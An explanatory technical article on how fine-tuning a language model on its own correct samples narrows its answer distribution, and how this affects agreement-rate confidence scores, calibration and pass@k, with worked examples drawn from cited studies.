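# Agreement between sampled answers as a confidence signal after fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions

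## Training on a model's own correct answers, and reading confidence from repeated samples

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Users ask a question ten or forty times, return the most common answer, and treat the share of samples that gave it as the model's confidence. Developers also sample repeatedly to get training data. They keep the samples that reached the right answer and train the model on them, which usually raises its accuracy and can also make its samples more alike. Any such change directly affects the confidence score, because the score measures only how alike the samples are.

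### Samples, traces and answers

How far the samples spread depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score z for every token, and the sampling program turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token twice as likely as another at T = 1 becomes four times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. An agreement rate between samples therefore applies only to the temperature at which it was measured.

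On questions that need several steps, models do better when they write out their working before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the final answer follows it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PaLM-540B, a Google model. The question asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one random sample, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

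Two different traces thus led to one answer, and for most purposes here only the answer counts. Add up the probabilities of all the traces r that end in a given answer a to a question q, and the result is the probability of that answer:

P(a | q) = Σ p(r | q), summed over every trace r that ends in a

The answer distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible answer. The modal answer is the one with the highest probability. In Henry's case, the most likely single trace ended in 40, but 25 could still be the modal answer because many moderately likely traces end in 25.

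### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, people supply these texts, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, which are expensive to write. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the model itself to generate more solutions, and it needs only questions with known final answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their procedure ran as follows.

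1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the reference solutions, so that it can write out a solution when given only a question.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training question from this model, at temperature 0.7.
3. Discard every solution whose final answer differs from the known one, or whose arithmetic fails a check in Python.
4. Remove near-duplicates by keeping one trace for each distinct list of equations. (3+4=7 and 4+3=7 count as different, since a model has to learn that order does not matter.)
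5. Add the survivors to the reference solutions and fine-tune on the whole set, starting again from the pre-trained model and not from the model that produced the samples.

For LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the test questions rose from 35.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.7% after RFT. The largest model in the experiment, with 33 billion parameters, did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in its correct samples. On average, the 33-billion model answered correctly in 88.7 of 100 samples per training question, against 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but only 2.78 distinct traces per question remained after step 4, against 5.25. It had overfitted the training questions and kept writing the same solution. Sampling at temperature 1.0 raised the number of distinct traces to 4.77, still fewer than for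 the smaller models. The sampler's accuracy on the training questions is therefore a poor predictor of the gain from RFT, and variety among the correct traces matters a lot.

The filter checks the final answer, so a sample that reaches the right number through faulty steps can pass, although the arithmetic check catches some of these. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this risk is small when answers are numbers, because a bad derivation seldom produces the right number by chance, and larger for true/false or multiple-choice questions. Some risk remains even with numbers. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that hand ratings of sampled retained solutions found right answers with wrong reasoning from both models it compared, more often from the smaller one.

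An earlier method, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), repeats the loop that RFT runs once. The model answers each training question once by greedy decoding, the developers fine-tune the original model on the traces that end correctly, and the improved model answers the questions again. This continues until accuracy stops rising. For questions that the model never solves, which would otherwise drop out of training, the developers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, have the model write a trace that leads to it, and train on that trace with the hint removed.

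*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) splits the loop into a Grow step and an Improve step, and tests the method on machine translation. In the Grow step, the model produces many outputs for each input. In the Improve step, the developers score the outputs with a learned reward model, since a translation has no single right answer to check against, and fine-tune the model on those above a threshold. They repeat the Improve step several times on the same outputs with a rising threshold before sampling new ones.

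Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a version of ReST called ReST-EM to problems with checkable answers. ReST-EM replaces the reward model with a right-or-wrong test, leaves out human solutions and restarts from the pre-trained model in every round. They point out that RFT corresponds to a single round of ReST-EM. Extra rounds improved results further, though the improvements shrank after the first couple.

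Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, describe RFT, the single-round method, as widely used in current models, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps sampling and updating on reward throughout training.

### What a set of samples can measure

Let ρ be the probability that one sample answers a given question correctly; it is the entry for the correct answer in the answer distribution. The average of ρ over a set of questions is pass@1, also called single-sample accuracy. (Many papers, Yuan and colleagues' among them, report the accuracy of the greedy answer in its place, which is close but not the same.) Now draw k independent samples. All of them miss with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

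pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

again averaged over questions. A question with ρ = 0.1 has a pass@10 of about 0.65. Another name for pass@k is coverage, and it can fall during training while pass@1 rises.

In practice ρ is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite batch of samples. If c of M samples are correct, Bansal and colleagues compute 1 − C(M−c, k)/C(M, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. This is the fraction of k-sample groups from the batch that contain at least one correct sample. With one correct sample in a batch of ten, the estimated pass@5 is 0.5.

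Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct sample. Majority vote, which Wang and colleagues call self-consistency, avoids this requirement by returning the most frequent of the k answers. On GSM8K, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 samples, without any training. Voting helps only when the correct answer is the model's most likely answer or close to it, and with enough samples it returns the most likely answer even if that answer is wrong. Voting also adds somewhat less accuracy after RFT. For LLaMA-7B in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a vote over 100 samples beat greedy decoding by 12.8 points before RFT and by 11.0 points after it, and the gain from voting also shrank for the other three models that improved with RFT. This would follow if the samples had become more alike, but a more accurate model also leaves fewer errors for the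 vote to correct.

The agreement rate comes out of the same count. It is the share of the k samples that match the most frequent answer:

agreement rate = (number of samples giving the most frequent answer) / k

The agreement score is the share of k sampled answers that match the most common one. As k grows, it approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer. When k is small, it tends to overestimate that probability, because even a model that never repeats an answer scores 1/k, and a single sample always scores 1.

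The agreement rate measures only the share of samples that give the most common answer, not how the other samples are distributed. Ten samples that split five against five score 0.5, and so do ten in which five agree and the other five all differ. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tests the difference between the shares of the top two answers, which is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

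Entropy takes every sampled answer into account. If p(c) is the share of samples giving answer c, the entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is zero when all the samples agree and larger when they spread over more answers. For free text, where "Paris" and "the capital of France" may be the same answer, semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning and then applies the formula to the groups. On problems with numerical answers, each distinct number forms its own group. Unlike a high agreement rate, high entropy suggests low confidence.

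### Why agreement should indicate confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed majority vote because they hypothesized that correct reasoning traces agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones. A hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty traces can go wrong in many ways and are less likely to reach the same answer. Votes from the sound traces therefore add up, while votes from the faulty ones tend to be spread across different wrong answers.

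If errors scatter, as the same hypothesis holds, a low agreement rate means that many traces reached wrong answers, so the most common answer deserves less trust. Wang and colleagues found that agreement rate and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K, and concluded that repeated sampling gives a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

Lyu and colleagues tested this more widely, on eight models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. They compared the agreement rate with several other scores, including the probability a model assigns to its own output. For LLaMA-70B, the agreement rate had a Brier score (a measure of error, defined below) of 0.154, against 0.252 for the output probability. The agreement rate beat the output probability for all five open models they tried.

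Using agreement as a confidence signal assumes that an unsure model scatters its answers. "Unsure" must mean more than "likely to be wrong", because a model that misreads a question the same way every time gives wrong answers that agree completely. Wang and colleagues needed the assumption to hold only as a tendency, and their evidence supported that. But they prompted their models with a few examples and did not fine-tune them, so they measured the correlation between agreement and accuracy before training on the models' own correct solutions could change the distribution of answers.

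### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on calibration and on discrimination. Calibration is how closely the score matches the actual rate of being right. Among questions with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% of the answers should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its actual values. Wang and colleagues conflate the two in a footnote, where they observe that a model gives nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, call the model poorly calibrated, and infer from this that it cannot tell the solutions apart. But poor calibration does not imply poor discrimination in general, as an example with ten invented questions shows. Scores A and B are agreement rates over 20 samples from two different models that get the same five questions right.

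| Question | Majority vote | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Score A averages 0.92 on questions where only half the answers are right, so it is grossly overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting the questions into bins by score and averaging the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of questions in the bin. Score A has an ECE of 0.44 with ten equal-width bins and 0.42 with five. Because ECE depends on the choice of bins, Lyu and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right,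 0 for wrong). Score A has a Brier score of 0.37. Lower is better on both measures.

Score B is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it gives every answer 0.50. Its ECE is still zero, since half the answers are right, and its Brier score of 0.25 is better than A's.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, distinguishes the two scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Score A ranks the right answer higher in all 25 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 1. Score B ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The Brier score depends on both properties, so it can be better for B than for A, or improve for reasons unrelated to ranking.

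The two faults also differ in how hard they are to fix. With a few questions whose answers are known, a user could find that A's scores below 0.95 go with wrong answers and rescale them accordingly. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can fix calibration without changing AUROC. It cannot break ties, because two questions with the same score still have the same score afterward. Suppose further training left the same five answers wrong but brought all ten questions to 20 matching samples out of 20. Every pair would be tied, and the scores could no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. Real training may not go that far, and it may change agreement by different amounts for right and wrong answers. But if it makes samples agree more often whether or not they are right, what can a user still learn from the agreement rate?

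## How training on correct-only samples concentrates a model's answers

RFT acts directly only on the training questions, where the filter removes every wrong answer. Users mostly ask other questions, and the effect on those depends on how the model generalises from the filtered data.

### What the filter does to the probabilities

Let x stand for a question, which leaves q free for the training target, and let y stand for one complete sample, meaning a trace together with its final answer. The model writes y with probability p(y | x). By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, a sample that passes the RFT filter equals y with probability

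q(y | x) = p(y | x) · 1[y is correct] / ρ(x)

Here 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and ρ(x) is the chance that one sample is correct. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(y | x) over the kept samples, where p̂ is the model in training. By a standard result, this loss is lowest when p̂ equals q, given unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution.

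Suppose a model has four possible traces for one question. Traces A and B end in the right answer and have probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. Trace C ends in a wrong answer with probability 0.45, and trace D in a different wrong answer with probability 0.15. Then ρ is 0.40, and q assigns 0.75 to A, 0.25 to B and 0 to C and D. Before training, the most likely answer was wrong, with probability 0.45. Under q, the right answer has probability 1, so all samples agree. A is still three times as likely as B, because the filter doesn't change the relative weights of the correct traces. Filtering a second time would change nothing, since q contains no wrong answers.

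According to the formula, RFT makes the model's answers to each training question identical without reducing the variety of correct traces. Real runs differ from the formula. With four samples per question, trace B has a 66% chance of never appearing, in which case the model trains as if A were the only solution. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 samples, which makes it rare to miss a trace like B. They also kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, so A and B would get equal weight if their equations differed, a flatter target than q.

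Their sampling temperature of 0.7 has the opposite effect, because p in the formula is then the distribution at 0.7. A token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is 2.7 times as likely at 0.7. A model that learned this distribution exactly would have the same 2.7 ratio at temperature 1, and sampling from it at 0.7 would raise the ratio to 4.1. These figures follow from the sampling formula and don't include the effect of the filter.

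*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures the removal of wrong outputs separately from the narrowing among correct ones. It covers post-training in general (all training after pre-training) and finds both effects, in proportions that depend on the task. On programming problems, for example, one reasoning model's correct programs had very similar structures. The conditioning formula predicts only the removal of wrong outputs, so any narrowing among correct traces after RFT must come from other parts of the procedure.

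### Why answers to new questions change

The model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that fits the training questions also changes its answers to others. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by making the model better at mathematics, which also helps on new questions. It can instead lower the loss by putting more probability on whatever answer the model already gives most often, because that answer is usually correct for the questions in a filtered training set.

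The filter also decides which questions those are. A question drops out of the data if all K samples miss, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)^K. At ρ = 0.01 and 100 samples, that is 37% of the time. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, examined samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba. It almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. On some of the problems with high error rates, it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. For such problems, the filter leaves few or no correct traces to train on. (Deng and colleagues used the samples to train other models, so the target there is the teacher's distribution conditioned on being correct.)

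Hard questions that stay in the training data supply few traces, which can make the model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer probability 0.9 and another 0.1 on each of 100 questions. It is well calibrated, so the favoured answer is right on 90 questions and the other answer is right on 10. Sampling each question 100 times and keeping every correct sample gives about 8,100 traces from the 90 questions and about 100 from the other 10, so 98.8% of the training traces give the favoured answer. If fine-tuning could change only the overall probability of the favoured answer, the loss would be lowest when that probability was 0.988. On new questions of the same kind, the agreement rate would then be about 0.99, but the majority answer would still be right only 90% of the time.

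Reference solutions do not have this skew, because every question has one. Keeping one correct sample per question would also remove the skew here, since nearly every question gets at least one in 100 tries. With only four tries, about two thirds of the 10 hard questions would have no correct sample to keep, and the best-fitting confidence would be 96%.

The arithmetic is exact for the invented model, but the effect is a conjecture for real RFT. Real fine-tuning also teaches the model to solve more problems, and it can change confidence by different amounts on different questions. Removing near-duplicate solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, also weakens the skew.

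### Overconfidence without a skewed dataset

Balanced data can also make a model overconfident if the model can fit them perfectly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) illustrates this with a two-class linear classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨w, x⟩, into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−⟨w, x⟩)). Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying the weights by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any decision. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

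On a test example that the classifier gets right with a weighted sum of 1, tripling the weights raises the probability of the right class from 73% to 95%. On an example it gets wrong by the same margin, that probability falls from 27% to 5%. In the simulation by Dang and colleagues, with 1,000 input dimensions and 400 test examples, the probabilities of the right class piled up near 0 and 1 while average accuracy kept improving.

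Dang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a linear classifier's weights grow without limit during training when a straight boundary can separate the data. They suggest only that something similar "likely arises" in large reasoning models, although they did find that pass@k fell for larger values of k during supervised fine-tuning of small language models.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, looked for the effect in the language model Llama-3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested on 500 others. They trained it on reference answers without reasoning traces, so this was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not RFT.

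| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The same pattern appeared with the 70-billion-parameter version, whose pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%. On AIME24, a set of harder competition problems outside the training distribution, the smaller model's pass@256 fell from 30.5% to 15.2%.

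Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model gives its greedy answer. When the model answers without traces, this is close to the probability of the modal answer, and so to the agreement rate over many samples. Confidence on the test problems rose with each training epoch, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct.

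Concentrating a model's answers can limit its pass@N. For example, a hypothetical model that always gives the same answer to each of two problems, and is right on one of them, has a pass@N of 50% for any N. A second model that gives the right answer with probability 0.1 on each problem has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@N exceeds 50% at seven samples and approaches 100% as N grows.

Chen and colleagues also prove bounds on how confident the best policy for pass@N can be, assuming that answers the model ranks higher are right at least as often. Both the upper and the lower bound fall as N grows. If the top answer is right two thirds of the time and the only alternative one third of the time, their formula gives the top answer a best probability of 1 for a single sample, 0.67 for two samples and 0.52 for eleven. A model that maximises single-sample accuracy therefore gives the same answer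 every time, so its agreement rate is 1 on every question.

Chen and colleagues also treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set, which is too loose. Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake far more than pass@1 does, and on a large enough sample of fresh questions it would favour calibrated probabilities. The two objectives coincide only when the model can get every question right, as it can when it memorises the training set. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about overfitting. Overfitting may be a particular risk in RFT because the model could already write every solution in the set before training, but this is an inference they did not test.

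They also found that training on easy problems does the most harm. During the first epoch, they measured how a training step on a fresh batch of problems would change the test loss for pass@256. Early on, problems of every difficulty lowered the loss, but near the end of the epoch the easiest ones raised it. This is relevant to RFT without a limit per question, which takes most of its traces from easy problems, though the training here used reference answers.

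### Testing the account with a cap on confidence

If overconfidence causes the fall in pass@N, a loss that limits confidence should prevent it. Chen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-probability that at least one of N samples gives the reference answer:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p̂)^N)

Here p̂ is the model's probability for the reference answer. The resulting training step equals the cross-entropy step multiplied by

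F = N(1 − p̂)^(N−1) p̂ / (1 − (1 − p̂)^N)

With N = 256, F is 0.88 when p̂ is 0.001, 0.21 when p̂ is 0.01, and almost zero when p̂ is 0.05. A question therefore has almost no effect on the weights once the model is nearly certain to find its answer in 256 tries. With N = 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

After four epochs with this loss, the model was much less confident in its greedy answers than after cross-entropy training, and its pass@N at large N was higher. The best training value of N was close to the number of test samples, and models trained with a large N did worse with only a few samples.

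The effect was milder with reasoning traces, which are what RFT trains on. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on MATH reference solutions that included the reasoning. They used repeated samples to estimate the probability of the modal answer, which is the agreement rate, and found that it rose only slightly during cross-entropy training. Pass@64 went from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five, while pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. With the capped loss, pass@64 was 64.3% and pass@1 was 7.8% after five epochs. The cap thus increased coverage but somewhat reduced single-sample accuracy, as the account predicts.

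The cap skips questions that the model already answers fairly well, and the version for traces skips any question with an estimated success rate above 10%. This shifts training toward harder problems, and the experiment cannot separate that shift from the lower confidence.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to RFT. A model searched for proofs of theorems that had none in the training data, and the researchers trained it further on the proofs it found, which a proof checker had verified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy raised the share of test theorems that the model proved within 16 attempts from 30.0% to 40.3%, and the share within 4K attempts from 55.55% to 58.55%. Training on verified output therefore does not always reduce coverage. The new proofs also added theorems to the training set, which may have offset any narrowing of the model's answers.

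### Sharpening and correctness as rewards

A model's answers can also narrow because training selects its most likely responses. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score that measures the model's own certainty and uses no outside check. Their theory uses the log-probability log p(y | x) as the self-reward. In one method they analyse, the developer draws N responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest self-reward. They prove that the model then converges towards its single most likely response if the original model gave enough probability to high-quality responses.

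Their second method uses reinforcement learning with a penalty β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The best solution is proportional to

p(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward. If r is the log-probability, this becomes p raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so at β = 1 it squares every probability and rescales the result to sum to 1. If r is instead 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, every correct trace gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and their ratios stay fixed. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches q, the target of RFT. The table applies both rewards to the four traces above.

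| Trace | Original probability | RFT target | Sharpened (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| B (right) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| C (wrong) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.62 |
| D (wrong) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 |

When a model's most likely reasoning trace is wrong, sharpening raises the agreement rate and lowers the chance of a right answer. Sharpening can still raise accuracy on average if correct traces tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave noticeably higher probability to correct responses to MATH problems than to incorrect ones.

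The RFT filter does not sharpen in this sense, because it selects samples by correctness and ignores likelihood. But the sampling method can sharpen. Huang and colleagues describe greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling as heuristics for sharpening. STaR trains on greedy samples, and Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. It is an open question how much of the narrowing after RFT comes from these sampling choices.

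### Reinforcement without a penalty

Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples and updates, so a small chance advantage for one trace can grow over time. Dang and colleagues study this in a bandit, a simplified problem in which each action ("arm") gives a fixed reward. Several good arms, which represent different successful strategies, give a reward of 1, and one bad arm gives 0. The policy starts with some probability on each arm and learns by REINFORCE, which makes rewarded actions more likely, or by GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of samples. They prove that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, the policy converges to a single good arm with probability 1.

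If two equally good arms each have a 50% chance of being drawn, drawing one and updating with a step size of 0.2 raises its probability to 55% and lowers the other's to 45%. The first arm is then more likely to be drawn next. GRPO strengthens this effect because it updates only when a group contains both good and bad arms, and each such update most favours the good arm that came up most often.

The published proof for REINFORCE has a gap. It requires every update to lower the odds against the leading arm on average. This fails when two good arms have probabilities of 70% and 30% and the bad arm has almost no probability, because a step of size 0.2 then raises those odds on average, from 0.429 to 0.436. Random sampling still moves the policy close to one arm for long stretches, since the updates shrink as it gets closer, but the proof does not establish that it stays there permanently.

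Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good arms keep their initial proportions, as in the conditioning formula. Training therefore cannot make the mix of good strategies more varied than it was.

One round of RFT lacks the feedback loop because a frozen model generates all the samples before training begins. Repeated rounds bring it back in a weaker form. If a correct trace happens to be missing from one round's samples, it becomes less likely in the next round, even though exact filtering would preserve its share. RFT could plausibly lose strategies this way over several rounds, but the bandit results do not prove this for language models.

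### Variety within a question and across the dataset

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute the narrowing to "forks in the road", their term for choices that the training solutions leave unexplained. In a synthetic task, the model had to follow a chain of equations from a known variable to a target, and two chains led away from the known variable. Solutions written forwards began with an unexplained choice between the chains, while solutions written backwards from the target required no such choice.

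Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each version for 16 epochs. With backward solutions, pass@k soon reached nearly 100% and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models became highly confident at the fork whether they chose the right chain or the wrong one. Reordering the equations, which leaves the problem the same, could also change their choice. When the researchers added a sentence explaining the choice to each forward solution, pass@k no longer fell, and after 16 epochs pass@32 was 1.00 for both models. This control rules out the direction of the solution as the cause.

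They then ran a test closer to ordinary mathematics, on GSM8K questions with solutions in prose or Python code. Both versions of the training set were half prose and half code. In one version, each question had solutions of only one type, and in the other, every question had both. When each question had only one type, pass@1 rose while pass@k at large k first climbed and then dropped sharply. When each question had both types, pass@k fell only slightly.

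The difference comes from how the models split their answers between prose and code on test questions. Models trained on the dataset-wide mix came to answer some questions almost always in code and others almost always in prose. Models trained on both types for each question kept a more even split. The result also held for Olmo-7B, an open model from a different family.

Fine-tuning had made the other solution routes unlikely but had not erased them. In a separate test on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin each solution with a token drawn with equal probability from their eight most likely first tokens. Late in training, this gave substantially higher pass@k than normal sampling.

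For RFT, this suggests that several different correct solutions to the same question preserve variety better than one solution each to many questions. Yuan and colleagues' procedure keeps several, while STaR keeps at most one per question in each round. In *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a model for writing GPU programs, RFT initially keeps every program that passes the checks for a given prompt, because training on a single canonical solution would make the model imitate a few common templates.

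But Nguyen and colleagues built their mixed datasets from other models' solutions in two deliberately different forms, while an RFT set contains only the model's own correct solutions. Conditioning on correctness doesn't change the relative frequencies of those solutions, so if 95% of them follow one strategy, about 95% of the kept ones will too, unless the developer removes duplicates. Gurung and colleagues make this point about independent sampling and tested RFT directly on Qwen3-4B, using programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 tries.

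With four samples per problem, pass@1 on the main test set rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, while pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. With 64 samples per problem, pass@1 reached 1.0% and pass@64 was 21.5%, almost the same as before training. On two other programming benchmarks, pass@64 changed little and mostly rose. These results come from RFT itself, and they show far less narrowing than Chen and colleagues found with direct answers.

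Self-training can avoid narrowing a model's answers if the developer changes how the model samples its solutions. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model writes each solution while seeing its earlier attempts, and is then fine-tuned on each one as an independent answer to the question. This raised both coverage and the variety of its outputs.

A model can vary its traces without varying its answers, for example by reaching the same answer in code half the time and in prose the other half. Nguyen and colleagues measured the mix of solution types and pass@k, but neither shows whether the wrong answers to a new question differ or match.

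## Why pass@k can fall while single-sample accuracy rises

Pass@1 and pass@k average over the same questions, but a change in ρ can affect them very differently. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one question from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers its chance on another from 0.1 to 0.01. Pass@1 rises because the gain is larger than the loss. With 32 samples, the model already solved the first question almost every time, so the gain there adds almost nothing. On the second question, the chance that at least one of 32 samples is right drops from 97% to 28%, so pass@32 falls.

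| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 47.0% | 64.1% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| After training | 48.0% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 63.8% |

Training improves pass@1 and pass@2 here but lowers pass@k for every k from three up. The gap closes only at several hundred samples, because the model's chance of solving the second question is small but not zero. As a rule of thumb, a question counts almost fully towards pass@k once ρ, the chance that a single sample is correct, exceeds about 3/k, since k samples then all miss it at most 5% of the time. Raising ρ further barely changes pass@k, but letting it fall well below 3/k lowers pass@k a lot.

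### A bound from the mean and the variance

Dang and colleagues express the effect of uneven accuracy as an upper bound on average pass@k:

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ((E[1 − ρ])² + Var(ρ))^(k/2)

E is the average over test questions, and Var(ρ) is the variance of ρ across them. Dang and colleagues call the average error rate, E[1 − ρ], the bias. The right-hand side falls when either the bias or the variance grows.

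All k samples miss a question with probability (1 − ρ)^k. By Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), the average of (1 − ρ)^k is at least the k/2 power of the average of (1 − ρ)². The average of (1 − ρ)² equals the squared bias plus the variance.

For a fixed pass@1, pass@k is highest when the model has the same chance of solving every question, and lowest when it always solves some questions and never solves the others. With a pass@1 of 50%, pass@8 is 99.6% in the first case and 50% in the second. Further samples help only if they can differ in correctness from the first, which is impossible on questions where the model's chance of success, ρ, is 0 or 1.

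The bound is weaker than it looks because, for k > 2, it depends only on k and pass@2. The convexity step requires k ≥ 2 and is an equality at k = 2, so the expression in the large brackets is exactly 1 − pass@2. In the two-question example, pass@2 rises, which raises the bound on pass@4 from 71.9% to 75.9%, while pass@4 itself falls from 64.1% to 52.0%.

Dang and colleagues write that the growing variance "directly explains" the drop in pass@k. Their intuition is sound, but the inequality doesn't prove it. At large k, pass@k depends mostly on how many questions have a ρ close to zero, which the variance only partly reflects. If every question started at a ρ of 0.5 and half rose to 0.95, the variance would grow and pass@k would rise at every k.

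### Measurements during supervised fine-tuning

This pattern dates back to at least 2021. According to Dang and colleagues, Cobbe and others fine-tuned models on the training questions of GSM8K, the dataset they published that year, and found that pass@1 kept improving while pass@k began to fall early in training.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs with supervised learning. The training data were 30,000 rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems from MetaMath, a published collection, so the models did not learn from their own samples. For each test problem, the researchers estimated ρ from 100 samples drawn at temperature 0.8 and used that estimate to compute pass@k. Pass@1 kept rising with longer training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

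For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, they compare the highest pass@k at any checkpoint with the value at the last one.

| Ways of choosing k answers | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, best checkpoint | 56.5% | 66.6% | 76.0% |
| Independent samples, last checkpoint | 54.7% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| The k most probable distinct answers, best checkpoint | 76.0% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| The k most probable distinct answers, last checkpoint | 73.0% | 81.4% | 87.8% |

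The losses are about two points at these values of k. The paper labels some of the best-checkpoint figures as Gemma's, so it is unclear whether they are Qwen's.

The lower two rows show what would happen if the model never repeated an answer. At the best checkpoint, the right answer was among the eight most probable ones on 90.1% of problems, but eight independent samples included it on only 76.0%. Much of the shortfall comes from repeated answers. The share of problems with the right answer among the top eight also fell by 2.3 points, so repetition explains only part of the decline.

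Dang and colleagues then measured the variety of the 100 samples per GSM8K test problem directly, for Gemma-2-2B, in three ways:

- **Answer diversity** is the number of different final answers divided by the number of samples.
- **Operation diversity** is the corresponding share of different sequences of arithmetic operations, such as 5 + 3 = 8 followed by 8 × 2 = 16.
- **Semantic diversity** relies on the average similarity between traces after a separate model has converted each trace into a vector.

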